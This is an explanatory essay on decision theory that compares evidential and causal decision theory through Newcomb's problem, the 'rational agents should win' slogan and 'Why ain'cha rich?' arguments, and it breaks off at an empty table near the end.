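# Decision theory as an account of winning, and the value judgements in it

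## Decision theory and the idea that rational agents should win

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given its beliefs and wants. The agent is usually one person, but it can be anything able to deliberate and act. Most philosophers, economists and statisticians who work on the subject start from the rule that an agent should choose the act that does best on average across the ways the world might be, judged by the agent's own values.

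The rule rests on the informal idea that a rational chooser should do well by their own aims. Some writers shorten this to "rational agents should win". Hardly anyone denies it, but two worked-out decision theories could each be seen as the exact version of the idea, and they give different answers to a simple problem with two boxes and some money.

### The parts of a decision problem

A decision problem has acts, states and outcomes. The acts are the agent's options, the states are the circumstances that determine what each act would lead to, and the outcomes are the results. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* begins with an example in which ten miners are in one of two shafts, A or B, and flood water is rising. A rescuer has enough sandbags to block one shaft but does not know which one the miners are in. If the rescuer does nothing, both shafts half fill and only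 the shortest miner drowns.

| | The men are in shaft A | The men are in shaft B |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbags at A | 10 survivors | no survivors |
| Sandbags at B | no survivors | 10 survivors |
| Leave both shafts open | 9 survivors | 9 survivors |

The table alone does not settle what to do. The rescuer also needs a utility for each outcome, which is a number for how much the rescuer values it, and a credence for each state, which is a degree of belief between 0 and 1. Credences over all the states add up to 1. The expected utility of an act A is then the average of its utilities, with the credences as weights:

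EU(A) = Cr(S₁) × U(O₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ) × U(Oₙ)

Here S₁ to Sₙ are the states, and O₁ to Oₙ are the outcomes of act A in those states. Suppose the rescuer counts each survivor as one unit of utility and thinks the two shafts equally likely. Blocking shaft A has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, blocking shaft B has the same, and blocking neither has 9. So the rescuer should block neither shaft.

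The rescuer knows that blocking neither shaft is not the best act given all the facts, because blocking the shaft the miners are in would save one more life. But people can't act on facts they don't have, and decision theorists ask what an agent should do given the information available. Anyone who wants to judge rationality by results therefore has to accept from the start that a rational choice can turn out worse than a reckless one.

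The word "expected" misleads people, because an expected utility is an average over possible outcomes and may not match any of them. In Schwarz's other early example, a forager is 80% confident that a mushroom is edible and 20% confident that it is deadly. A good meal has utility +1, going hungry −1, and death −100. Eating the mushroom has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−100) = −19.2, against −1 for leaving it. A forager who eats it gets either +1 or −100, and the average is so low because death, though unlikely, is so bad.

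The usual method of assigning utilities goes back to Frank Ramsey in 1926 and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains it with a traveller who would rather holiday in Cardiff than Bangkok, and in Bangkok than Amsterdam. Amsterdam gets 0 and Cardiff gets 1. Bangkok's utility is the chance of Cardiff at which the traveller is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery between the other two cities. If that chance is three in four, Bangkok gets 0.75. The zero and the unit are arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer, and only the relative sizes of the gaps are meaningful. For the same reason, the numbers can't be compared across people. Two travellers may both put Bangkok at 0.75 even though one longs to visit Cardiff and the other merely dislikes it least. The method also assumes that the traveller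 values a lottery at its expected utility, which is itself a claim about how a rational person treats risk.

### Norms, descriptions and the agent's ends

A normative theory of choice is about what rational agents would do, whereas a descriptive theory is about what people actually do. Economists and psychologists use descriptive theories to predict and explain behaviour. The same formula can serve as both kinds of theory. For example, economists have used expected utility to explain why people buy insurance. If people's purchases don't fit the formula, it fails as a description, but it may still be correct as a norm, because the people may be choosing badly.

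Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, distinguishes another use of the theory, as a guide that an agent consults while deciding. Someone could think expected utility is the right standard for judging choices and still advise against calculating it, if most people calculate badly and do better with rules of thumb. Schwarz makes the same point with the example of someone out for a walk. The expected utility principle determines which acts are rational but doesn't specify the mental process that produces them.

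On the usual view, normative decision theory takes the agent's ends as given. Thoma describes it as an account of taking suitable means to one's ends, "whatever those ends may be". Schwarz's miners example illustrates this. Some philosophers think it wrong to sacrifice the shortest miner, even to avoid a gamble with ten lives. By their values, the rescuer should block one of the shafts, and a decision theorist who takes those values to be the rescuer's own would not object.

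Utility is different from both money and pleasure. Early writers on gambling averaged sums of money, but the same sum matters less to someone who already has a lot, so in the eighteenth century Daniel Bernoulli and Gabriel Cramer each proposed averaging utility instead. Thoma points out that if rationality meant getting the most pleasure for oneself, nobody could rationally give up some of their own pleasure to make someone else happier. Theorists who think utility is psychologically real now mostly take it to be strength of desire or preference, and a person can strongly desire someone else's happiness.

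The Prisoner's Dilemma shows what difference this makes. Police question two partners in crime separately. If both confess, each serves five years; if both stay silent, each serves one; if only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight. A prisoner who cares only about their own sentence does better by confessing whatever the partner does. Confessing means five years instead of eight if the partner confesses, and none instead of one if the partner stays silent. Decision theorists say that confessing dominates silence. Now suppose the prisoner cares about the total time the two of them serve. Silence reduces the total from ten years to eight if the partner confesses, and from eight to two if the partner stays silent. Silence now dominates, so this prisoner wins by staying silent, even though the possible sentences are the same.

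Not everyone accepts that ends lie outside the theory. Thoma notes that those who think some ends are irrational in themselves regard expected utility theory as at best an incomplete account of practical reason. A review of José Luis Bermúdez's *Decision Theory and Rationality* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews describes a broader normative theory, which also assesses whether the agent ranked the outcomes in an acceptable way.

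Even filling in the table requires some judgement about what matters. An outcome has to include everything the agent cares about, but if any difference may count, an agent can excuse almost any pattern of choice by relabelling the outcomes. Somebody who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C seems to have circular preferences, but they can reply that "A when the alternative was B" and "A when the alternative was C" are different outcomes. The philosopher John Broome's answer is that two outcomes count as different only if it is not irrational to prefer one to the other. That may well be the right rule, but it requires a view about which preferences are reasonable before anyone calculates an expected utility.

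### Two ways to average

The simple formula above works only if the states do not depend on the acts. Studying for an exam, for example, changes the chance of passing. A student who overlooks this might conclude that not studying dominates, because it is more fun whether they pass or fail. To correct the mistake, the student should weight each outcome by how likely the state is *if* they perform the act. In Schwarz's version, the student is 90% confident of passing with study and 20% confident without. The utilities are 1 for passing and −8 for failing after study, and 5 for passing and −2 for failing without it. Studying then scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying scores 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6.

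The word "if" is where the theories divide. Evidential decision theorists take it to mean ordinary conditional probability, the credence the agent would have in a state on learning that the act had been done. Under evidential decision theory (EDT),

EU(A) = Cr(S₁ given A) × U(A and S₁) + … + Cr(Sₙ given A) × U(A and Sₙ)

Causal decision theorists object that an act can be evidence for something it does nothing to bring about. Toss a coin of unknown bias and get heads, to take a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*. Heads on the next toss is now more probable, yet the first toss has no influence on the second. What should count in a decision, they say, is influence. There are several formulas for this, which agree in ordinary cases, and David Lewis's version of 1981 is the easiest to set beside the one above. Let K₁ to Kₙ be complete hypotheses about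 how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on what the agent does. Under causal decision theory (CDT),

EU(A) = Cr(K₁) × U(A and K₁) + … + Cr(Kₙ) × U(A and Kₙ)

The credences in this formula are not conditional on the act. This makes no difference in the student's case, because studying is both a cause of passing and evidence of it.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard case in which it does make a difference comes from the physicist William Newcomb. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard of it from a mutual friend, as Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) recounts, and published it in 1969. Nozick reported that almost everyone he asked thought the right answer was obvious, but that they were divided about evenly between the two possible answers.

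An agent faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. A predictor has already forecast the choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted that the agent would take both. The predictor is right 99% of the time, both for people who take one box and for people who take two. The agent knows all this, wants only money, and values each dollar equally.

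| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Take EDT first. Given that the agent takes one box, the credence that the box is full is 0.99. Given that the agent takes both, it is 0.01. So:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

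Followers of EDT take one box because, by their calculation, it has a much higher expected payoff. With these sums, one-boxing would still come out ahead with a far less accurate predictor, as long as its accuracy was above 50.05%.

Two causal hypotheses matter under CDT. Either the opaque box is full whatever the agent does, or it is empty whatever the agent does. The agent has credence q in the first hypothesis.

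- One box: q × $1,000,000
- Both boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more for every value of q, so an agent should take both whether they are nearly sure that the box is full or nearly sure that it is empty. The predictor's record affects how much money the agent can hope for, but not which act is better.

Two-boxers have an argument that needs no formula. Schwarz asks the reader to imagine a friend who has seen inside the opaque box and wishes the agent well. The friend will signal "take both" whether the box is empty or full. The agent knows in advance what the advice would be, and it seems odd to go against it merely because no such friend exists. Unlike the rescuer at the flooded mine, the agent knows which act is best in the light of all the facts. One-boxers answer that the agent's only goal is money, that people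 who take one box almost always leave with a million, and that it is strange to call taking both the better means to that goal. There is a separate, long-running dispute about the fact that one-boxers end up richer.

The two calculations reflect different views of what a choice is for. An EDT agent picks the act that would be the best news, and one-boxing is good news because it is evidence that the million is in the box. Defenders of CDT say the point of choosing is to bring about good outcomes, and that one-boxing can't affect whether the million is already there.

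This matters even if there are no near-perfect predictors. Suppose the selfish prisoner's partner thinks so similarly that the prisoner is 80% confident they will both make the same choice. Counting each year in prison as −1, confessing scores 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 0 = −4 under EDT and silence scores 0.2 × (−8) + 0.8 × (−1) = −2.4, so the EDT prisoner stays silent. The CDT prisoner confesses, because neither prisoner's choice affects the other's.

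### "Rational agents should win"

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence researcher who wrote about rationality for a general audience, had the impression that most philosophers working on Newcomb's problem were two-boxers. In *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), he answered them with a principle that he placed above every other: "Rational agents should WIN." An agent who cares about other people wins by making them happy, and one who cares about the world a million years from now wins by making that world go well, so winning does not have to be selfish or short-sighted.

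The post mostly argues for changing the order of reasoning. Philosophers had started from a notion of the reasonable choice and then had to explain why reasonable people left with $1,000. Yudkowsky wanted to start with the agents who leave with the most money, work out what they are like, and define "reasonable" from that. On this view, any rule of reasoning could be revised, including Bayesian probability theory, which he otherwise trusted. He would give it up if it earned systematically less than some alternative purely because of the decisions it led to.

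Yudkowsky holds a strong form of the doctrine that ends are given, in which an agent's goals are not open to revision. The philosopher Vann McGee had argued that a rational agent's utilities must have an upper limit, because an agent without one is vulnerable to a series of bets that is certain to lose. Yudkowsky replied that he values longer life without limit. In his view, a theorist who tells him to value it less, so that a favoured method of reasoning comes out well, has changed the definition of winning to suit the method.

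Some two-boxers complain that Newcomb's predictor pays people for being irrational. Yudkowsky replied that it would be unfair to pay only people with a certain gene, or only people who list their options in English and pick the last in alphabetical order, but Newcomb's predictor pays anyone who will take one box, for whatever reason. He also proposed, as a test, that a person should never claim to be more rational than someone else while envying only that person's choice.

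He admitted that none of this was a knockdown case against CDT, and he did not set out the rival theory he said he had. Both camps can accept the slogan as it stands, because most of the two-boxers he was writing against thought that taking both boxes *was* the winning move, given the poor options the predictor had left them. The *Causal Decision Theory* entry cites a result by Andrew Bacon (2022) that only followers of CDT maximise the expectation of actual value, which sounds a good deal like winning.

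Some readers took Yudkowsky's phrase "rationalists should win" as a promise that anybody who called themselves a rationalist would get whatever they wanted, without effort and whatever their disadvantages. On 3 April 2009 he published a restatement, *Rationality is Systematized Winning*, and said he might have to stop using the phrase. He had meant to warn against an excuse. People who keep losing by a method they were taught console themselves that they behaved reasonably and that the world was unfair. If a supposedly irrational rival beats you systematically and predictably, he wrote, it is time to reconsider what you think is rational.

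The meaning of that sentence depends mainly on the words "systematically" and "predictably". Because of them, the rescuer isn't at fault for failing to save the tenth miner, and someone who buys a lottery ticket and happens to win gets no credit. People tend to drop the qualification, though. A later forum post, *Rationality is not (exactly) Winning*, calls the short version "a bit of a trap" but grants that it was a useful corrective for people whose rituals of logic got in the way of their real goals.

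Even with this qualification, the slogan leaves four questions open, and Newcomb's problem raises all of them. One is what wins or loses, which could be the single act of taking the boxes or the standing disposition that the predictor detected. A causal decision theorist can consistently say that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to take one box but irrational to take only one. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky later helped to develop, focuses instead on the algorithm that produces the choice.

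The idea that rational agents should win leaves open the point of view from which to count the winnings. Before the predictor has examined anyone, causal and evidential theorists agree that one should bind oneself to taking one box, since doing so causes the predictor to fill it. Once the box is full or empty, causal theorists recommend taking both boxes, while evidential theorists still recommend taking one.

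Which method wins also depends on which problems are counted and how much weight each gets, since a method that does well with Newcomb's predictor may do badly elsewhere. Yudkowsky excluded the being who rewards genes and kept the one who rewards predicted choices, and he needed some principle for drawing the line there.

The last question is what attitude to take to risk. Both formulas average over outcomes, which is a choice about how to treat risk. An agent who looked only at the worst outcome of each option would see $0 in the one-box row of the table and $1,000 in the two-box row, and would take both boxes without considering causes or evidence. Schwarz rejects that rule in general, because it would stop a farmer from giving 100 poisoned sheep an antidote that works 999 times in 1,000, on the grounds that the worst case is that they all die with or without it. But an agent can give the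 worst case more weight than its probability without looking only at the worst case, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) counts risk aversion among four major challenges to the claim that expected utility theory covers all rational preferences.

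## The argument that rational agents should end up richer

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers usually end up far richer than two-boxers, and they have long teased two-boxers about it by asking "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Philosophers now use the question as the name of an argument against causal decision theory:

1. People who take one box predictably end up with more money than people who take both.
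2. Everyone who faces the boxes wants the same thing, which is money.
3. A rational method of choosing does not predictably get people less of what they want than another method gets others who face the same choice.
4. So taking both boxes is irrational.

The first premise follows from the description of the predictor, and the second is part of the story. If the predictor is right 90% of the time, one-boxers average $900,000 and two-boxers average $101,000.

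Two-boxers can't attribute their lower winnings to bad luck. *Riches and Rationality* (Gallow 2021) presents the dispute as a conversation between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe, after both have played the game. Chloe points out that she could have won $1,001,000. Erica answers that over many games a player's average winnings will almost certainly be close to the expected amount, so anyone could have predicted Chloe's bad luck from the way she chose.

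Most critics dispute the third premise. Some deny that money held at the end is the right measure of a rational method, and others deny that one-boxers and two-boxers face the same choice.

One-boxers assume what they want to prove if they say that a rational choice is one that maximises expected return. Wells (2019), in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, points out that the expected return in this calculation is the same as EDT's expected utility. He thinks the argument works better as an inference to the best explanation. Followers of EDT get richer in Newcomb's problem, and supposedly the best explanation is that they choose rationally and followers of CDT do not.

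### Riches reserved for the irrational

Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the standard reply in 1978, and Lewis defended it in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981). Lewis says two-boxers never turned down a million, because there was no million there when they chose. On his account, the predictor "pre-rewards" only the people it expects to choose irrationally, by putting the million in place before they choose.

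Wells supports the reply with a variant in which an observer fills the opaque box for anyone who seems to have blue eyes. Suppose blue-eyed players tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both. The one-boxers end up far richer, but each of them leaves $1,000 behind for nothing. Nobody would call that rational, not even followers of EDT, because players who know their own eye colour learn nothing about the box from what they choose. Wells then supposes that Newcomb's predictor works from a brain scan and fills the box for people with a neural property that most one-boxers have and most two-boxers lack. He thinks this predictor favours people with the property just as the observer favours people with blue eyes, so the one-boxers are richer because they had better opportunities.

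A one-boxer can reply that the two cases are relevantly different because players know their eye colour before they choose but don't know what the scan found. Taking one box is strong evidence that it found the right property. The comparison will persuade people who already think such evidence shouldn't affect a choice, but it gives others little reason to change their minds.

Gallow takes another example from Gibbard and Harper, in which both boxes are transparent. Fred sees a million in one box and $1,000 in the other, and takes only the million. Erica found the first box empty when she played. She agrees that Fred was wrong to leave $1,000 he could see, yet he is richer than she is. So even a one-boxer has to admit that riches are not always evidence of rationality. Erica replies that two people make the same choice only if they have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires.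 Fred had different evidence, so she doesn't think his winnings count against her. She still counts Chloe's winnings against Chloe, because neither woman could see into the opaque box.

The dispute therefore depends on what "the same choice" means. Schwarz, in *Why ain'cha rich?*, a blog post on Arif Ahmed's book *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), sets out three answers:

- Ahmed, who defends EDT, groups decisions by the information the agent has when choosing. Everyone facing the closed box then faces the same choice, and one-boxers do better.
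- Schwarz groups them by all the relevant facts outside the agent's control, including what is in the box. Someone choosing between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 then faces a different choice from someone choosing between nothing and $1,000, and two-boxers do better by $1,000 in each group.
- Defenders of FDT put even the players with transparent boxes into one group, whatever they see. In that group the richest are those who would leave a visible $1,000 behind.

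To show why the grouping matters, Schwarz imagines a dinner for decision theorists. Those who endorsed CDT choose from a five-star menu, and those who endorsed EDT choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The first group eats better, but that is no evidence for CDT. Ahmed had complained that two-boxers can't justify comparing only players with the same box contents unless they assume their own view. Schwarz admits this, but says that Ahmed can't justify his grouping either. He concludes that "Why ain'cha rich?" arguments between decision theories "always beg the question".

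Lewis had come to a similar verdict by a different route. He asked whether one-boxers must at least agree that a predictor *could* make irrational people rich. If they must, the wealth of one-boxers would prove nothing by anybody's standards. So he tried to invent a predictor who would do to EDT what Newcomb's predictor does to CDT, by leaving a million exactly when it expects the choice that is irrational under EDT. One-boxing is rational under EDT if the million is more probable given one box than given two, by a margin of more than 0.001. There are three possibilities:

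- One-boxing is irrational under EDT. The predictor then rewards it, so the million is almost certain given one box and almost impossible given two. But that makes one-boxing rational.
- Two-boxing is irrational under EDT. The predictor then rewards two-boxing, which makes two-boxing rational.
- The two choices tie. Neither is then irrational, so the predictor never leaves a million. But without a million to hope for, taking both boxes is better by $1,000, and there is no tie.

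Each possibility leads to a contradiction, so there can be no such predictor. Two-boxers know before they choose that the choice they consider rational will pay badly and the one they consider irrational will pay well. Followers of EDT can never be in that position. Lewis, a two-boxer, was disappointed by this result. He called it a standoff, in which one-boxers can consistently treat their riches as proof that they chose rationally, and two-boxers can consistently deny this. Bales also holds, in *Richness and rationality*, that the argument does not resolve the debate over CDT.

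### Cases in which followers of EDT end up poorer

Lewis's proof rules out only a predictor who rewards one particular choice. Other philosophers have looked for different problems in which followers of EDT end up poorer. Frank Arntzenius, who in *No Regrets* (2008) finds both CDT and EDT unsatisfactory, proposed a series of bets on baseball. The Yankees beat the Red Sox in 90% of their games. Before each game, the agent must place one of two bets. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before the agent bets, a perfect predictor tells them whether the bet they are about to place will win.

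If the agent hears that they will win the bet, they gain $2 instead of $1 by betting on the Red Sox. If they hear that they will lose, they lose $1 instead of $2 by betting on the Red Sox. An agent who follows EDT therefore bets on the Red Sox every time and averages 0.1 × $2 − 0.9 × $1 = −$0.70 a game. Arntzenius's CDT agent ignores the announcement, because on its own it has no bearing on which team will win. This agent bets on the Yankees and averages 0.9 × $1 − 0.1 × $2 = $0.70 a game.

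Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on "Why ain'cha rich?"*, object that the example is subtly incoherent and that Arntzenius averages the returns over the wrong population of acts. Wells agrees that the example fails and explains why the population matters. Before the announcement, the agent expects to lose money by betting on the Red Sox, but EDT does not yet favour that bet. After the announcement, EDT does favour it, and among people who have heard the same announcement, those who back the Red Sox always finish $1 ahead of those who back the Yankees. So the agent never expects to do worse by following EDT. Schwarz thinks this answer judges the bets by EDT's own standard. He says everyone can see that the EDT bettors still end up poorer.

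Wells found a problem on the other side too. Suppose a follower of CDT expects to bet on the Yankees and hears that the bet will lose. They should conclude that the Yankees will lose, which makes the Red Sox the better bet. But if they now expect to bet on the Red Sox and lose, the Yankees look better again. Agents who know themselves well can't count on the 70 cents, because they can't be sure they will always back the Yankees.

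Wells designed his own case to avoid these difficulties. A distributor tosses a fair coin and puts a $6,000 cheque in a box for heads or a $4,000 invoice for tails. The agent can take the box free or pay $3,000 for the same box. If that were the whole problem, nobody would pay. But once the box is closed, a predictor forecasts whether the agent will pay for it, and then sets a light:

- The light is on if the box holds the cheque and the predictor expects the agent to take it free.
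- The light is off if the box holds the invoice and the predictor expects the agent to pay for it.
- In the other two cases the predictor tosses another fair coin to decide.

The agent can look at the light for nothing, or pay a $2,000 fee to choose without seeing it.

To keep the sums simple, suppose the predictor is never wrong. The light is on, and the agent follows EDT. If they pay for the box, the predictor must have expected it, and in that case the light could be on only if the box held the cheque. Paying therefore means a certain gain of $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. If they take the box free, the predictor must have expected that instead. The light would then be on every time the box held a cheque and half the time it held an invoice, so the probability of a cheque is two in three. The expected gain is 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000, or about $2,667. The same reasoning gives the other expected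 gains under EDT:

| | Pay $3,000 for the box | Take the box free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |
| Light not seen (before the fee) | −$2,000 | $1,000 |

A follower of EDT who looks at the light pays for the box whatever they see, and loses $2,000 on average. If they know this about themselves, they will pay the $2,000 fee to avoid looking and then take the box free. The box gives them $1,000 on average, so they lose $1,000 overall. A follower of CDT reasons that taking the box free is $3,000 better whatever is inside. This agent never pays for anything and gains $1,000 on average. Wells also considers a predictor who is right 99% of the time, and both agents make the same choices as before.

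Followers of EDT can't object here that the agents had unequal opportunities. A fair coin determines what is in the box before the predictor acts, so both agents find the cheque half the time.

One objection is that followers of EDT would do just as well as followers of CDT if they could bind themselves in advance to skip the fee and take the box free. Wells replies that his CDT agents can't bind themselves either and still end up richer. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) raise another objection, citing later work by Ahmed, that the two agents don't face the same decision problem because they start with different expectations about what they will do after seeing the light. That is correct by Erica's definition of "the same choice". But the agents have different expectations only because they follow different theories. If that blocks the comparison,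 it's hard to see how any sequence of choices could count against a theory.

Agents who follow CDT can still end up poorer when everyone has the same opportunities. In *Why Take Both Boxes?*, Spencer and Wells, who are two-boxers, attribute the wealth of one-boxers to the fact that they nearly always choose in rooms with over a million dollars. But they also describe a game in which every room holds $105 and agents who follow standard CDT end up poorer. A player presses a white or a black button and gets what is in the box of that colour. A predictor has put $100 in the box it expects the player not to choose and left the other empty. Pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5, but the predictor correctly predicts 90% of right-handed presses and only 50% of left-handed ones. Whichever box holds the money, pressing a given button with the right hand is worth $5 more, so standard CDT favours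 the right hand. Right-handed players average 0.1 × $100 + $5 = $15, and left-handed players average $50. Spencer and Wells conclude that pressing with the right hand is irrational. They still think it is rational to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but they give a different argument for it.

Isaacs and Levinstein's own case against EDT doesn't involve an unusual predictor. Lewis objected that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", because its followers act to get good news even when the act does nothing to improve matters. Isaacs and Levinstein agree, but they think Newcomb's problem doesn't prove it, because followers of FDT also take one box and don't do it for the sake of the news.

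In their example, kidnappers toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they will free their prisoner, John, and if it lands tails, they will torture him. Before he learns the result, John sees a light in each of two rounds. After heads, each light has a 90% chance of being green and a 10% chance of being red. After tails, the chances are reversed. Whenever John sees a red light, he can pay $1 to rig the lights so that any later one will be red. The kidnappers erase his memory after the first round. John now sees a red light, and he is certain that he would make the same decision every time he saw one.

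If John doesn't pay, he should be 90% confident that the coin landed tails. If he does pay, both lights may be red, with the second one rigged, and the probability of torture is then still 90%. Or he may have seen green first, in which case the green and the red cancel out and the probability is 50%. He doesn't know which round he is in, so his confidence should be somewhere in between. On one minority view, John learns only that he sees red at least once, so paying makes no difference to his confidence. To avoid that dispute, Isaacs and Levinstein add a second coin, which makes one light bright and the other dim so that they never look the same. John's confidence that he faces torture is then 90% if he doesn't pay and about 86.7% if he does. If he cares much more about torture than about a dollar, EDT favours paying.

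Paying has no effect on the coin. Prisoners who pay are tortured exactly as often as prisoners who don't, and they are a dollar or two poorer. They just see more red lights, which makes each one a weaker sign of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to paying a migraine-warning service to send false alarms so that each alarm is less worrying. They conclude that "Why ain'cha rich?" reasoning counts against EDT in this case.

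Someone who groups decisions by the agent's information, as Ahmed does, could answer that torture follows a smaller share of the occasions on which a prisoner sees red and pays. That's true, but it makes the grouping look worse than it did in Newcomb's problem, because the one-boxers at least got the money, whereas paying spares no prisoner from torture.

### Wealth held and wealth created

In Gallow's dialogue, Erica links rationality to riches. Two-boxers who reject her version of the link could deny that there is any link, but Chloe finds that too drastic and tries to work out what it is. She first proposes comparing how the chosen option did with how the other would have done in the same run of games. In Newcomb's problem this comparison supports two-boxing, because taking both boxes always earns $1,000 more.

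The argument fails in a game with two doors. A predictor that is right 80% of the time leaves $100 behind the door it expects the player not to open. Someone who always opens the black door averages $20 and would have averaged $80 by opening the white one. The reverse is true for someone who always opens the white door. The argument therefore implies that both choices are irrational, but Chloe thinks a rational choice must be possible.

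Chloe next tries comparing how players would do if nobody could predict them. Erica answers with a game in which the player takes one of two envelopes, X or Y. Y always holds $20. X holds $100 if the predictor expected the player to take Y, and nothing if it expected them to take X. The predictor is right 90% of the time. Chloe's new rule is to take X seven times in eight, which earns her an average of $11.25 a game, while Erica takes Y every time and gets $20. Chloe can say only that she would have done as well as anyone if she had been unpredictable. She admits this is no use to someone who knows she is predictable.

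Her last proposal is to let each player have their own long run and count only what their choices added to it. For a choice between A and B, with K₁ to Kₙ as the causal hypotheses used in CDT,

Wealth created by A = Cr(K₁ given A) × [U(A and K₁) − U(B and K₁)] + … + Cr(Kₙ given A) × [U(A and Kₙ) − U(B and Kₙ)]

A is irrational if B creates more wealth, or destroys less. The credences are conditional on the act, as in EDT. But each bracket compares the two acts with the circumstances held fixed, as a causal theorist would. The formula gives these results for the three games:

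| Game | Choice | Average winnings | Wealth created |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box | $900,000 | −$1,000 |
| Newcomb's problem | Both boxes | $101,000 | $1,000 |
| Two doors | Either door | $20 | −$60 |
| Two envelopes | X | $10 | −$10 |
| Two envelopes | Y | $20 | −$70 |

Either door is now permissible, because nobody can avoid wasting $60. In Newcomb's problem, the two-boxer has on average $101,000 in front of her and takes it all, while the one-boxer has $901,000 and leaves $1,000 behind. Chloe compares Erica to an heir. The size of an heir's fortune doesn't tell us whether they invest well, because we also need to know how large it would have been if they had invested differently.

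Erica suggests measuring earnings by how much a player's fortune rises when they choose. Chloe replies with a version of the game in which the predictor pays any million into the player's bank account the day before. Erica agrees that this is the same game in all relevant respects, and she would still leave the $1,000. But by her measure she would then earn nothing, while Chloe would earn $1,000.

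Gallow's proposal gives two-boxers an account of winning to replace the third premise, but it has an awkward result in the envelope game. Chloe has to take X, although she expects to end up with half as much as Erica. Erica calls this silly. Chloe accepts that the world can reward irrationality and leave rational people poor. Someone who wants only money may well ask why they should care how much of it they created.

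The conversation ends with Erica and Chloe discussing whether Erica deserves credit for the million. Erica says she gave up the thousand to get it. Chloe answers that the predictor could have made all its forecasts before the first game, so nothing Erica did in any of the games brought her a million. Erica accepts that she didn't cause the million to be there, but she still thinks she should get credit for it because leaving the thousand behind is evidence that the million is there. Chloe can't understand this, and they leave the question for another day.

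By this point the two sides agree on every number but disagree about whether an agent deserves credit for what the predictor gave her because of the kind of chooser she is, or only for what her act caused. Erica and Chloe want money equally, so wanting it does not settle the question.

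## What it could mean for one theory to do better than another

Erica and Chloe agreed on every number and still disagreed about who had done better. In a blog post called *The lack of performance metrics for CDT versus EDT, etc.*, Caspar Oesterheld argues that this difficulty is general. Decision theorists have no agreed way to tell whether one theory does better than another, even on a single problem. He suspects that settling on a measure is about as hard as settling on a decision theory, and calls the task "decision theory-complete". The phrase borrows loosely from computer science, where a problem is complete for a class if a method for solving it would also solve every other problem in the class.

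We lack a theory-neutral measure of performance, meaning one that does not already assume one of the theories being compared. Measures that do assume one are easy to find. If you compare the average winnings of people who take one box with those of people who take both, you are using EDT's formula. Working out what each option would pay with the contents of the box held fixed uses CDT's. Oesterheld thinks it is fairly easy to match plausible measures with plausible theories, so choosing a measure more or less amounts to choosing a theory.

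Even a rule that appeals only to experience isn't neutral between decision theories. Oesterheld (2018), in *Doing what has worked well in the past*, shows that an agent who learns to repeat whatever has worked well ends up following EDT. Someone who plays Newcomb's game many times and keeps a record will find that taking one box has paid about $979,000 more on average. The record leaves out what the other choice would have paid in the same game, which is the figure a causal theorist wants.

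Some people reply that the utilities in a decision problem already measure performance. The utilities rank the outcomes, but they don't determine which outcomes to compare. People who make this reply point to a Prisoner's Dilemma between two exact copies of one person. With the sentences used earlier, two copies who follow CDT both confess and serve five years each. Two copies who follow FDT, and so choose as if settling what every copy of their reasoning will do, stay silent and serve one year each. If we compare the two pairs, the copies who follow FDT do better. But a causal theorist compares what a prisoner gets by confessing with what the same prisoner would have got by staying silent, and on that comparison confessing is better.

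Oesterheld's claim is a conjecture supported by examples, and someone may yet find a neutral measure. But advocates of particular theories often write as if they already had one. *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2023) says that timeless decision theory, a close relative of FDT, "consistently wins" on such problems. It also describes the goal of decision theory as formalising a criterion of rightness that matches educated intuition. If intuition sets the standard, the wins support the theory only as far as the intuitions behind them are sound, and two-boxers have different intuitions.

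### Eight readings of "better"

Most people would probably say that one theory is better than another if its recommendations lead to better outcomes for the agent. The blog post *Decision Theory Anti-realism* begins with this answer and says that it works well enough in daily life but is ambiguous in the cases where CDT and EDT disagree.

To show why, the post describes someone who has fallen off the Empire State Building and is passing the fifth floor. "Floating Decision Theory" recommends floating gently to the ground, and otherwise agrees with CDT. Floating would have a much better outcome, but nobody would count this in the theory's favour, because the person can't float. In Newcomb's problem, if the predictor has correctly expected an agent to take one box, the agent is also, in a sense, unable to take two. Anyone who calls two-boxing better for that agent has to say what would have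 been different if the agent had taken both.

A commenter on the post objects that a decision theory only has to handle the options people give it. Someone who remembers they are wearing flying boots should float. The objection is right, but it doesn't settle which options a predictable agent has.

The post lists eight comparisons people might have in mind and works out the first two for Newcomb's problem. The other results in the table assume that agents act on their theories and that a 99% accurate predictor examines those agents after their makeup is in place.

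| The comparison | Result in Newcomb's problem |
|---|---|
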